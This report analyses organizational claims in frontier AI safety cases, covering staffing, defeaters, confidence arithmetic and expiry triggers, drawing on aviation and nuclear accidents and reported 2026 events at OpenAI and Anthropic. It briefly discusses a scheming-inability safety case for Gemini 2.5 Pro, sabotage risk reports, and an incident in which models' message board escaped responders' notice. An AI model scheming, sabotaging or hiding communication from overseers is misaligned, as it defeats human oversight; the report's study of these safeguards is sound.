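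ONR's guides are good evidence of what the regulator expects, but they don't show that companies meet those expectations or that the practice prevents accidents. AI developers probably reorganize far more often than power stations do, though ONR makes some allowance for organizations that change. For a site under construction or being dismantled, it accepts a series of baselines, with "hold points" at which the company confirms that the right people are in place before the next phase. A developer could do the same before each large training run and each release.

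### The missing controller at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich control center had rostered two controllers that night, with nobody to cover their breaks. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explains how one of them came to be working alone.

The night roster had once listed three controllers, so that two could work while the third took a break. By unwritten custom, the break became a long one in quiet hours. When the center was short of staff, it cut the roster to two, but the controllers kept the long break, which left one of them working alone. An auditor couldn't have learned this from the roster, which still listed two names, and would have had to visit the control room late in the evening or ask the controllers what they did.

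The investigators found that managers had tolerated the practice for years, but nobody had assessed its risks. An independent audit in December 2000 had reported no critical safety problems. The center had written conditions for working alone during the day, when a supervisor had to monitor the traffic and a colleague nearby could help. At night the supervisor had gone home, and a controller also did part of the supervisor's job.

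One controller could cope on most nights, but that night technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual warning of converging aircraft, and a delayed airliner needed guidance into another airport. The controller handled the airliner from a second radar screen, ten feet from the first according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. By the time he turned back to the other two aircraft, they were already too close together.

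The BFU thought one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely, so it didn't attribute the accident to staffing alone, but it named the tolerated practice as one of the systemic causes. The center's utilization at night was low on average but far too high for a few minutes. A capacity claim therefore has to cover the busiest periods as well as the average. If the center had assessed the move from three controllers to two before making it, someone might have asked who would work during the break.

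AI developers could make the same mistake with misuse alerts, which is a reason to send some of the unannounced test alerts at night.

### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI hasn't published a baseline, but three reported changes to its safety staff show how the claims would work.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for these areas. Constantin concluded that no single team still had the whole picture, though nobody appeared to have lost a job.

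If OpenAI had made a continuity claim that named the Preparedness team, the change would have cast doubt on that claim. Jain could now be the person who understands the findings from every area together, but a reporting line shows only that the findings could reach Jain. Notes showing that Jain read them all before a release would be much better evidence. The competence claim would still hold as long as the same specialists were doing the work. Capacity is harder to judge, because people who join another team often take on its other duties.

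David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, wrote in an essay published by The Atlantic on 3 October that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he had also led transparency work on the safety team. He wants developers to work more like the nuclear and aviation industries, and Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

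OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Both accounts could be true, because a company can stop training after a serious incident, as OpenAI did in August, and still give its reviewers too little time for an ordinary launch. Robinson was well placed to know, so his complaint is a good reason to examine the capacity claim. But it isn't a measurement, so an auditor would want to compare it with the backlog and the hours people worked.

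His departure also affects continuity, since few people can have followed 12 launches from the same position. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes him as saying that three and a half years made him "among the longest-tenured employees". If so, most of his colleagues know about the company's earlier safety decisions only from documents or other people. The competence claim looks safer, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so someone else could at least produce the report.

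At about the same time, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation, as Bot Mutiny points out. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak says he heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

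The staffing claims don't depend on who is right about the cause of the dismissals. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. Any claim that two people could do each of those jobs would be in doubt until OpenAI identified who remained. If the second person was one of the other two dismissed researchers, OpenAI would have lost the backup as well. The cause matters more for the escalation path, because the researchers fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

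Whether a team can keep up after losing staff depends on how many people it can spare. If three people leave, a team of ten with work for eight falls behind, but a team of 100 with work for 80 still keeps up, and its average wait would rise only from 4 reviews to 4.7.

| Event | Capacity | Competence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the Preparedness work | Stands if the specialists kept the same time for it | Stands | In doubt until someone demonstrably reads all the results |
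| Robinson's resignation | In doubt because of his complaint about pace | Stands if a colleague can oversee the launch reports | In doubt unless he handed over his knowledge of earlier launches |
| The three dismissals | Depends on the team's slack | In doubt for contact with METR and for preserving monitoring | Stands unless one of the three held the whole picture |

OpenAI chose when to divide the Preparedness work and when to dismiss the researchers. Under a rule like condition 36, it would have had to assess the reorganization beforehand, and probably the dismissals too if they left a safety role empty. OpenAI didn't control when Robinson resigned, but if a baseline had named a deputy, his colleagues would have known who was taking over the safety reports.

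## What counts as a defeater of an organizational claim

Most doubts about an organization, like David Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches at OpenAI, weaken a claim without disproving it. A safety case records each one as a defeater, and its author needs a rule for how much a defeater weakens the argument.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for more rigorous safety arguments, distinguish two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Here is one of each against the claim that the head of evaluations can stop a release:

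- Rebutting: the release log shows that a model went out in March after the head of evaluations had refused it, and nobody signed an override.
- Undercutting: the company's only evidence is a drill, and the managers who accepted the refusal knew that it was a drill.

The author can answer the undercutting defeater by finding better evidence, such as a real dispute. But the March release would still count against the claim, even if the author found better evidence of the same power from other months. The author has to show that the log is wrong, revise the claim, or change the company.

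Outside reviewers used both types against a safety case that Google DeepMind published as a research paper in 2025. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise, an organizational one, was that people working under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so.

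*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites two accidents at other companies to rebut this premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because one change made through the ordinary process was enough. The reviewers also undercut the premise by reporting that they found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees where Google DeepMind had described its support as "threat modelling and examples".

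The undercutting defeater is the stronger of the two. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, although the damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeded it. Google DeepMind could also reply that its own controls would have caught both changes. To be convincing, it would have to describe those controls, and the reviewers' complaint was that the paper left them out.

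### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the author builds the argument for safety, searches for defeaters, records them, and then refutes or sustains each one. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which every identified doubt has been dealt with and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain if someone has examined them and whoever accepts the case consciously and openly accepts them too.

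One way to search is to ask whether the company would have the same evidence if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a measure of this. If a is the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it when the claim is false, then:

Weight of evidence = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

Suppose the claim is that reviewers read the test results closely. A reviewer who skimmed is about as likely to sign an approval form as one who read everything, so the signed form has a weight near zero. A comment that identifies a real error might turn up in 40% of careful reviews and 2% of careless ones, which gives it a weight of about 0.9. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers. A rough comparison of the two chances is enough to show that the form provides almost no evidence for the claim.

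Recording a defeater takes more than a sentence. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) drew on 46 papers and found that several published defeaters were too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." An equally vague organizational defeater would be "unless staff are under pressure". The paper proposes a standard card that gives the claim under attack, who raised the doubt and why, what would trigger the problem, how serious it would be, whether anyone has resolved it, and what risk remains afterward. The card also gives the reason for dismissing a defeater, so that a later reviewer can disagree.

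### Following one defeater to the top claim

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks, filling in part of the template with hypothetical details. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that don't exist yet, so the company argues that it would notice a new type and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The seven-day limit matters because, in this example, no new type of attack has ever caused $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection.

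The evidence for a shutdown within one day is a successful test of the emergency protocol. The steps below show one course a defeater could then take. The defeater and the rule for its effect come from the paper, but the findings in steps 3 and 4 are invented.

1. A reviewer produces evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. This undercuts the test, because a calm rehearsal may not represent a day when a shutdown would cost the company money.
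2. The author records the defeater against the claim about the one-day shutdown. That claim now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it: the seven-day limit, the claim that the model poses no risk of new types of attack, and the top claim.
3. The company investigates. It could refute the defeater with records of a real shutdown that staff completed within a day despite objections from the sales team. Instead, the records show that the last real shutdown took four days because executives asked for alternatives.
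4. The defeater is now a sustained defeater. Detection, revision and shutdown would take ten days, so the history of damage in the first seven days no longer supports the argument.
5. The top claim stays unsupported until the company changes something, for example by letting the staff on duty shut the model down without asking an executive.

"Unsupported" means that the company has lost its stated reason for calling the model safe, not that the model is dangerous. A defeater that exactly contradicts a claim makes it false rather than unsupported. The rule applies as soon as someone raises the defeater, so a company can't keep its top claim by postponing the investigation until after launch.

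The card partly prevents people from using this rule to block a release with invented objections, because reviewers can quickly dismiss an objection that has no rationale. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also suggest first investigating the defeaters that are most likely to be sustained and take the least effort to resolve. Many organizational defeaters take little effort. A company can find out in an afternoon how long its last shutdown took, whereas investigating a doubt about a model's hidden abilities could take a team months.

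Clearing every defeater is hard. Barrett and colleagues studied a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and listed 18 defeaters with the target, status and severity of each. New controls had made one obsolete, and the other 17 were unresolved. One of the unresolved defeaters was organizational: working with the agent might change employees' behavior in ways nobody could foresee. Barrett and colleagues rated it as severe and said that more evidence could not resolve it.

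A company can accept such a doubt only if the rest of the argument still holds despite it. Someone then has to assess the remaining risk, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 gives no method for doing so. At a minimum, the decision-maker should sign a statement of the doubt and the reason for accepting it. The external review criticized Google DeepMind for listing defeaters to its own case and calling them important without explaining why the risks they left were acceptable.

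### A catalogue from past accidents

An author can also look for organizational defeaters by studying how other organizations failed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its main idea from research on the space shuttle Challenger. Normalization of deviance is a gradual process in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the breach as normal. It can happen without anyone being reckless. The paper identifies four mechanisms behind it, which an author can turn into defeaters.

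| Mechanism | Defeater | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Reviewers must prove that a model is dangerous before managers will hold it | Managers answer written objections by asking for proof of harm |
| False assurance from past success | The case treats earlier releases without an accident as evidence that a more capable model is safe | Reviewers accept the same odd result in one release after another, without a new investigation |
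| Structural secrecy (the way an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it) | A serious finding can stay with the team that made it | An auditor picks ten serious findings from the testers' notes, and some are missing from the decision-maker's papers |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Outside evaluators depend too much on the developer to report a serious fault freely | The developer limits what they may test, or must approve their reports |

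The Challenger launch shows how production pressure can reverse the burden of proof. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the O-rings sealing the boosters would fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next approval easier. By 1986, according to Barkett and colleagues, people who wanted a delay had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe.

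When there isn't enough data to tell whether a launch is safe, the decision depends on whether someone must show that it is safe or that it is unsafe. A claim about hold authority should therefore state what happens in that case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts does this by making a pause the default.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, so information about them never reached people with the authority and knowledge to act. OpenAI's July incident was similar, because what staff knew about the models' message board didn't reach the leaders of the response in time.

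The paper's example of weakened oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. One sign of weakened oversight has already appeared in AI, where OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes the post weaker as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that METR left anything out.

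The catalogue can help an auditor decide where to look, but it can't show what they will find. Barkett and colleagues, who call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical", argue by analogy and don't measure drift at any AI developer. They also chose cases that ended in disaster, so we can't tell from them how many organizations showed the same signs and had no accident. The resignations and policy changes they cite could equally come from companies that are learning.

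They propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. Changes to its safety policy should follow new safety findings if it is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. An auditor could check this by listing every revision beside the events of the preceding weeks. A single revision would prove little, because competitors in this industry release things so often that nearly any revision will come soon after a release.

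### Combining confidence in several claims

Even after the author has dealt with the defeaters, some doubt remains about each claim, and it adds up. Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine the confidence in claims that must all be true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the n claims, the product method multiplies them:

Confidence in all = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one, which gives a minimum:

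Confidence in all ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both methods to the argument about the seven-day limit. The argument has seven components: the evidence for detection, revision and shutdown, an assumption behind each piece of evidence, and the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. To be 95% confident in the limit, the company needs about 99.3% confidence in each component under either method (0.95^(1/7) for the product method and 1 − 0.05 ÷ 7 for the sum of doubts). When confidence in the three pieces of evidence was a more ordinary 60%, 90% and 80%, overall confidence fell to 20% by the product method and zero by the sum of doubts.

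Few organizational claims could reach 99.3%. By the formula used earlier for disputes over releases, a company would need about 418 disputes without an improper override to put the 95% upper bound on the override rate at 0.7%, and no developer will have such a record. The seven components are also only a small part of one argument about one type of harm.

Under both formulas, every additional claim that is at all doubtful lowers the total, so a case that states its organizational premises gets a lower figure than the same case with those premises left out, even though leaving them out only hides the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. That comparison is fair only if both versions state the same premises.

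### When one cause breaks several claims

The product method assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change how likely the others are to fail. Organizational claims are rarely independent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that the same budget and team might serve detection, revision and shutdown. They also list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts method, but the minimum confidence that method gives holds however the claims are related, because overlapping failures only make the total doubt smaller than the sum.

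As an invented example, suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of three claims: the testers will find a serious fault, the reviewers will spot it if the testers miss it, and staff will report it if both fail. There is an 8% chance that managers cut the schedule, which would defeat all three claims. The other causes of failure are independent.

| | With no shared cause | With a possible schedule cut |
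|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 73% | 86% |
| At least one claim is true | 99.9% | 92% |

If the argument needs all three claims, the shared cause makes the product method too pessimistic, because the failures tend to happen together. If the claims are separate lines of support for one conclusion, such as "a serious fault will not go unnoticed", the method is too optimistic, by a much larger margin. The shared cause raises the chance that all three fail from 1 in 1,000 to 80 in 1,000. The second and third lines of support add almost nothing, since whatever breaks the first will probably break them too.

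Some claims are more likely to hold when others fail. For example, if a manager keeps moving the same two people between reviewing and answering reports, one job goes well when the other goes badly. In the extreme case, where only one of the three claims can fail at a time, the chance that all are true is 70%, which equals the sum-of-doubts minimum and is slightly below the product of their probabilities.

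Engineers have often mistaken duplicated equipment for independent protection. Leveson points out that the blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well, which failed in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, had redundant units that could all fail from the same cause. She adds that tests had disproved the independence of Challenger's O-rings years before the fatal flight, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the NASA center where the launch decision was made. Structural secrecy therefore kept a known shared cause of failure from the people who needed to know about it.

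A safety case author can look for shared causes in a company by listing, beside each claim, the schedule, budget, manager and records it depends on. An entry that appears beside several claims may point to a single defeater that can be recorded against all of them. The author can then look for support that the same cause wouldn't undermine. For example, a schedule cut can make reviewers careless, but it doesn't disable software that blocks a release without their approval.

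### Whether the probabilities are guesswork

Many safety engineers would object to putting probabilities on any of this. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposed methods, all of which could produce implausible results.

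The objection is particularly strong for organizational claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to make such estimates more systematic by giving 50 copies of a small language model different expert roles and having them revise their answers over several rounds. The panel gave a 66% chance that evaluators bias their choice of tasks under pressure, and a 67% chance that developers' incentives discourage shutdowns. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers barely changed. But seven of the eight defeaters they tried, on quite different subjects, got estimates between 62% and 73%, so the panel hardly distinguished one from another. It also had no information about any particular company.

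Leveson's test needs no such estimates, because it depends only on whether an assumption could plausibly fail. A meteorite could hit an airliner, but this is so implausible that engineers can ignore it. A manager overruling a reviewer is plausible, so the safety case has to address it. Leveson anticipates the objection that plausibility is just probability under another name, and she partly concedes it. But she argues that people make fewer errors when they choose between "possible" and "impossible" than when they choose a number. People tend to call an event unlikely if they can't easily imagine how it would happen, and her test makes them look for ways it could.

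Because nearly everything about an organization could plausibly fail, her test helps an author choose which doubts belong in the case but not which to investigate first. To set that order, the author can count how many claims each defeater would invalidate and consider how much harm would follow, without estimating the defeater's probability.

Some of the arithmetic also holds despite the objection. The 99.3% figure follows from the 95% target and the number of components, not from a guessed probability. A developer can use it to see how much certainty its argument requires. If nobody at the company would claim that much certainty about a colleague's behavior in a crisis, the developer needs a different argument.

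### Who should raise defeaters

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they notice evidence for it more readily than evidence against it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare them to defense lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as someone argues the other side. They recommend three rounds of challenge. First, the safety case's writers imagine that it has failed and ask why. Then colleagues who didn't help write it look for more defeaters, and finally outsiders do the same.

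Outsiders may notice what insiders have come to regard as normal. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, held two workshops to look for defeaters, with British defense staff and experts from the United States and Germany. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further by having a separate team build a "countercase", which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

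The review of Google DeepMind's case included three countercases. In one, the reviewers argued that tests of a model can't justify releasing a system capable of severe harm unless the company also provides assurance about its processes and organization. The review took six people one day a week for three months. That is too slow for a launch a few weeks away, but organizational claims often carry over from one release to the next, so outsiders could start reviewing them before the new model exists.

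Outsiders also know less about the company. The reviewers couldn't establish which of Google's teams used the model or what oversight applied to them. An employee might know that the people assigned to read the logs stopped in May, which an outsider would have no reason to ask about. The best organizational defeaters will therefore often come from staff, who need a way to submit them without going through the people who wrote the case.

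A company could still choose easy defeaters and refute them all, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". A simple score would encourage this. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that reports the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, such as 38|40. The safety case's author could raise that score to 48|50 by adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them, even if the two left unresolved were that nobody reads the alerts and that nobody can stop a release. The list would be harder to manipulate if staff and outside reviewers could add to it directly, and if marking a defeater as resolved required the agreement of someone other than the author.

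## When a safety case should expire

A defeater affects a safety case only if someone raises it. If the staff who read misuse alerts move to another project and nobody mentions it, the claim that they read the alerts stays in the case, apparently supported, for as long as the model is in use. An expiry trigger prevents this by making a claim lapse at a set point unless someone confirms that it is still true. Anything that depends on a lapsed claim loses its support until someone reviews it, just as it would under a sustained defeater.

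### Four kinds of trigger

A claim can lapse on a date, after an event, when a measurement crosses a threshold, or when expected evidence doesn't arrive. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The staffing claim lapses on 1 March | Slow changes that nobody thought worth reporting | Anything that goes wrong between dates |
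| Event | The authority claim lapses if the head of evaluations leaves, a reorganization moves the post, or the launch date moves | Sudden changes, on the day they happen | Events that the author didn't foresee or that nobody reports |
| Measured threshold | The capacity claim lapses when reviews take up more than 80% of the reviewers' time | Gradual decline, before the next date | Whatever the measurement leaves out, such as careless reviews |
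| Missing evidence | The alert claim lapses if the result of the monthly test alert isn't on file by the fifth | A check that has quietly stopped, or an owner who has left | False records, and renewals that people sign out of habit |

Event and threshold triggers work only if someone reports that the event happened or the threshold was crossed, and that person may be the manager who caused the problem. If nobody reports it, the claim stays in force. A claim that expires on a set date, or when required evidence is missing, lapses without anyone having to act, so every claim that has to stay true needs at least one of these two triggers as a backstop. Renewal should also require new evidence, because a signature alone is easy to give.

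Setting expiry dates too close together can make evaluations less thorough. Anthropic moved from evaluating every three months to every six months in 2024, partly because elicitation had been rushed. Anthropic also found that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Some important events happen outside the organization that wrote the case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice. A hospital that builds a tool on such a model can't use a model change as an event trigger unless the developer agrees to announce it.

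Thresholds can stop working when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Telling that a new model is better than the last one is easier than telling whether it has reached an absolute level, so a comparison can be a better trigger.

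### Leveson's scheme for monitoring assumptions

Leveson's method for monitoring safety assumptions applies some terms and ideas from assumption-based planning to engineered systems and the organizations that run them. The research organization RAND developed assumption-based planning mainly to help US Army clients plan years ahead. Leveson's method has four main parts, illustrated here for an AI developer.

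- A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is dangerously weak. If test alerts take longer to answer each month, the team may be losing its ability to respond.
- A signpost marks a foreseen change for which the company has already planned a response. If managers expect to merge two safety teams next year, the plan can require a new assessment of the staffing claims before the merger.
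- Assumption checking means asking, during operation, whether each assumption still holds. It can reveal changes that nobody foresaw, such as a popular new product that takes up the reviewers' afternoons.
- Prepared actions either keep an assumption true or limit the harm if it fails. Software that blocks an unapproved release does the first, and a trained reserve team does the second.

The company should prepare the actions in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance, and Leveson expects it to be a problem when a warning conflicts with other pressing goals. A manager who learns a week before launch that the alert team is understaffed has a strong incentive to decide that the figures are misleading. If the company has already agreed what to do, the manager has to do it or openly refuse.

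The next table fills in Leveson's four fields for the claim that staff examine at least 95% of serious misuse alerts within four hours. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Two trained people are on duty for serious alerts at all hours, and no other work takes them away |
| How to check | Internal audit compares the roster with the login records for the alert queue, and sends an unannounced test alert at night |
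| When | Monthly, and within two working days of any change to the team, its manager or its duties |
| What to do if it fails | The head of misuse response brings in trained reserves within 24 hours. If that isn't possible, the company limits the model's riskiest functions to vetted customers until the team passes another test |

The login records could give the earliest warning. If they show one person at work where the roster lists two, as happened at Überlingen, the auditor can act before anyone misses an alert. The last row takes the most preparation because the company has to train the reserves, vet the customers and rehearse the restriction in advance.

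At least one company has used the method on its own management. *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline* (Braganza and Hirsch, 2025) describes a dashboard with four indicators, each tied to an assumption. One assumption is that frontline employees are willing and able to report hazards, which the airline checks through a survey and the rate of safety reports. Another is that executives have enough expertise, which it judges by their education, years in the industry and time in each role. The dashboard became a standing item at the airline's Safety Review Board meetings.

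This is good evidence that a company can set up such a program, and the project took only about six months. The presentation doesn't show that the indicators predict accidents, because it uses fictitious data and gives no example of a warning that proved correct. The measure of executive expertise would also work poorly for AI, because 20 years in the industry may be a weak indicator of how well someone understands this year's models.

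### Precedents for expiry

Buhl, Sett and colleagues' sketch of a safety case expires once the model outgrows its allowances for later improvement, or capability buffers. The buffer for further training is "over 10%" of the computing used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Developers can measure this from their own records. (Taken literally, "over 10%" gives the allowance a minimum and no maximum. A real case would need to specify that the developer must write a new one once further training exceeds 10%.)

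The buffer allows for a year of progress in prompting and software, but users might make that much progress in three months. It therefore runs out at a threshold of progress rather than on a date, and the developer has to keep testing the model with the newest tools to find out whether users have reached it.

Buffers are also hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, and replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates. A staffing buffer is easier to measure. An author could write, for example, that the review team can lose one person and still keep up, so the capacity claim lapses when a second person leaves.

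British law requires periodic review of safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator or owner must thoroughly review the safety case within five years of its acceptance, and at least every five years after that. The regulator can also order a review at any time and receives a summary of the results. *Thorough Reviews*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that the case exists for the lifetime of the installation, and that the review is meant to give confidence that it "continues to be fundamentally sound".

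Changes between reviews require revisions to the safety case. Under the regulations, only some revisions need the regulator's acceptance before they take effect, in practice those that materially change the case. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. Replacing one qualified reviewer with another would need only a note in the file, while removing the reviewers' power to stop a release would need approval first.

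One provision would suit AI developers less well. If a new company takes over an installation, the law treats anything the previous company did to comply as done by the new one. This makes sense for a steel platform because the takeover doesn't change the structure, although the new company may need to revise the safety case's sections on management. If one AI developer bought another, nearly every organizational claim in the safety case would need checking.

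UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator attaches a metric and a threshold to a claim in the safety case, so crossing the threshold calls that claim into question. For example, a company might claim that its cars keep a safe distance from cyclists and count how often they come closer. A useful metric such as miles driven isn't a safety performance indicator unless a claim depends on it.

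Lee and colleagues propose something similar for AI, linking the claims in a safety case to live metrics. They argue that a conventional safety case changes little until the next design change or certification cycle, whereas developers may still be discovering what an AI system can do after its release. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show that the approach works for a frontier model. For organizational claims, the main benefit of such links is that they establish in advance which part of the safety case is affected when a metric worsens, for example when the share of alerts answered on time falls to 90%.

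### How long a false premise can last

A premise can fail the day after a check, and the company then needs time to respond once the next check finds the problem:

Longest exposure = time between checks + time to respond

If checks happen every 90 days and a response takes 30 days, a model could stay in use on a false premise for up to 120 days. If failures are equally likely on any day, the average exposure is half the check interval plus the response time, or 75 days. The last column of the table assumes a launch every six weeks.

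| Time between checks | Time to respond | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Launches during the longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 30 days | 395 days | 213 days | 9 or 10 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 120 days | 75 days | 2 or 3 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 45 days | 1 or 2 |
| 30 days | 7 days | 37 days | 22 days | 0 or 1 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | 11 days | 0 or 1 |

The 120-day exposure lasts nearly three six-week periods, so it is more likely to include three launches than two. If reviews took place every five years, as the offshore ones do, more than 40 models could come out between reviews.

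One release every six weeks is somewhat faster than OpenAI's recent pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, then GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November, an average of about nine weeks apart. At that pace, it could release one or two models during a 120-day exposure.

The table assumes that every check finds the problem. If a quarterly check has a 50% chance of finding the problem, the average exposure rises from 75 to 165 days, because the company needs two checks on average instead of one. Exposure also has no upper limit, since any number of checks in a row could miss the problem. A thorough quarterly check can therefore be better than a careless monthly one.

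The company can protect new launches by requiring that every organizational claim a release depends on has been renewed within the past seven days. A model could then launch on a false claim only if the claim became false during that week or the check missed the problem. The company should also hold new launches as soon as a check finds a problem, without waiting for the 30-day response to end. Neither rule helps with models already in use, so those models still need regular checks.

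Anthropic's published schedule leaves a longer gap. Its Risk Reports can be six months apart, and since July 2026 Anthropic has allowed each report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. If a safety team broke up the day after that cutoff, outside readers might not learn of it for about seven months, though Anthropic's board and staff would probably know much sooner. Anthropic promises updates between reports only when a new model poses greater risks or is significantly more capable, so a change in the company doesn't require one.

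### What should happen when a claim lapses

A company is more likely to follow a rule whose consequences start small and grow if nobody fixes the problem. If every lapsed claim meant withdrawing the model, managers would have a strong incentive not to admit a lapse. The deadlines in this example are invented.

| Step | What the company does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Someone outside the team finds out whether the claim is still true | Within five working days of the lapse |
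| Limits on new releases | No model that depends on the claim can launch | After five working days without an answer, or at once if the claim is false |
| Restriction | The company turns off risky functions or limits them to vetted customers | After 20 working days without a repair, or at once if a safeguard isn't working |
| Withdrawal | The company takes the model out of service | If restriction can't bring the risk back to an acceptable level |

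A company's first response when a claim lapses should depend on what the claim supports. If the head of evaluations is a day late renewing a claim, a review is enough. If nobody is reading serious misuse alerts, the company should restrict the model immediately, because an attacker could exploit the gap that night.

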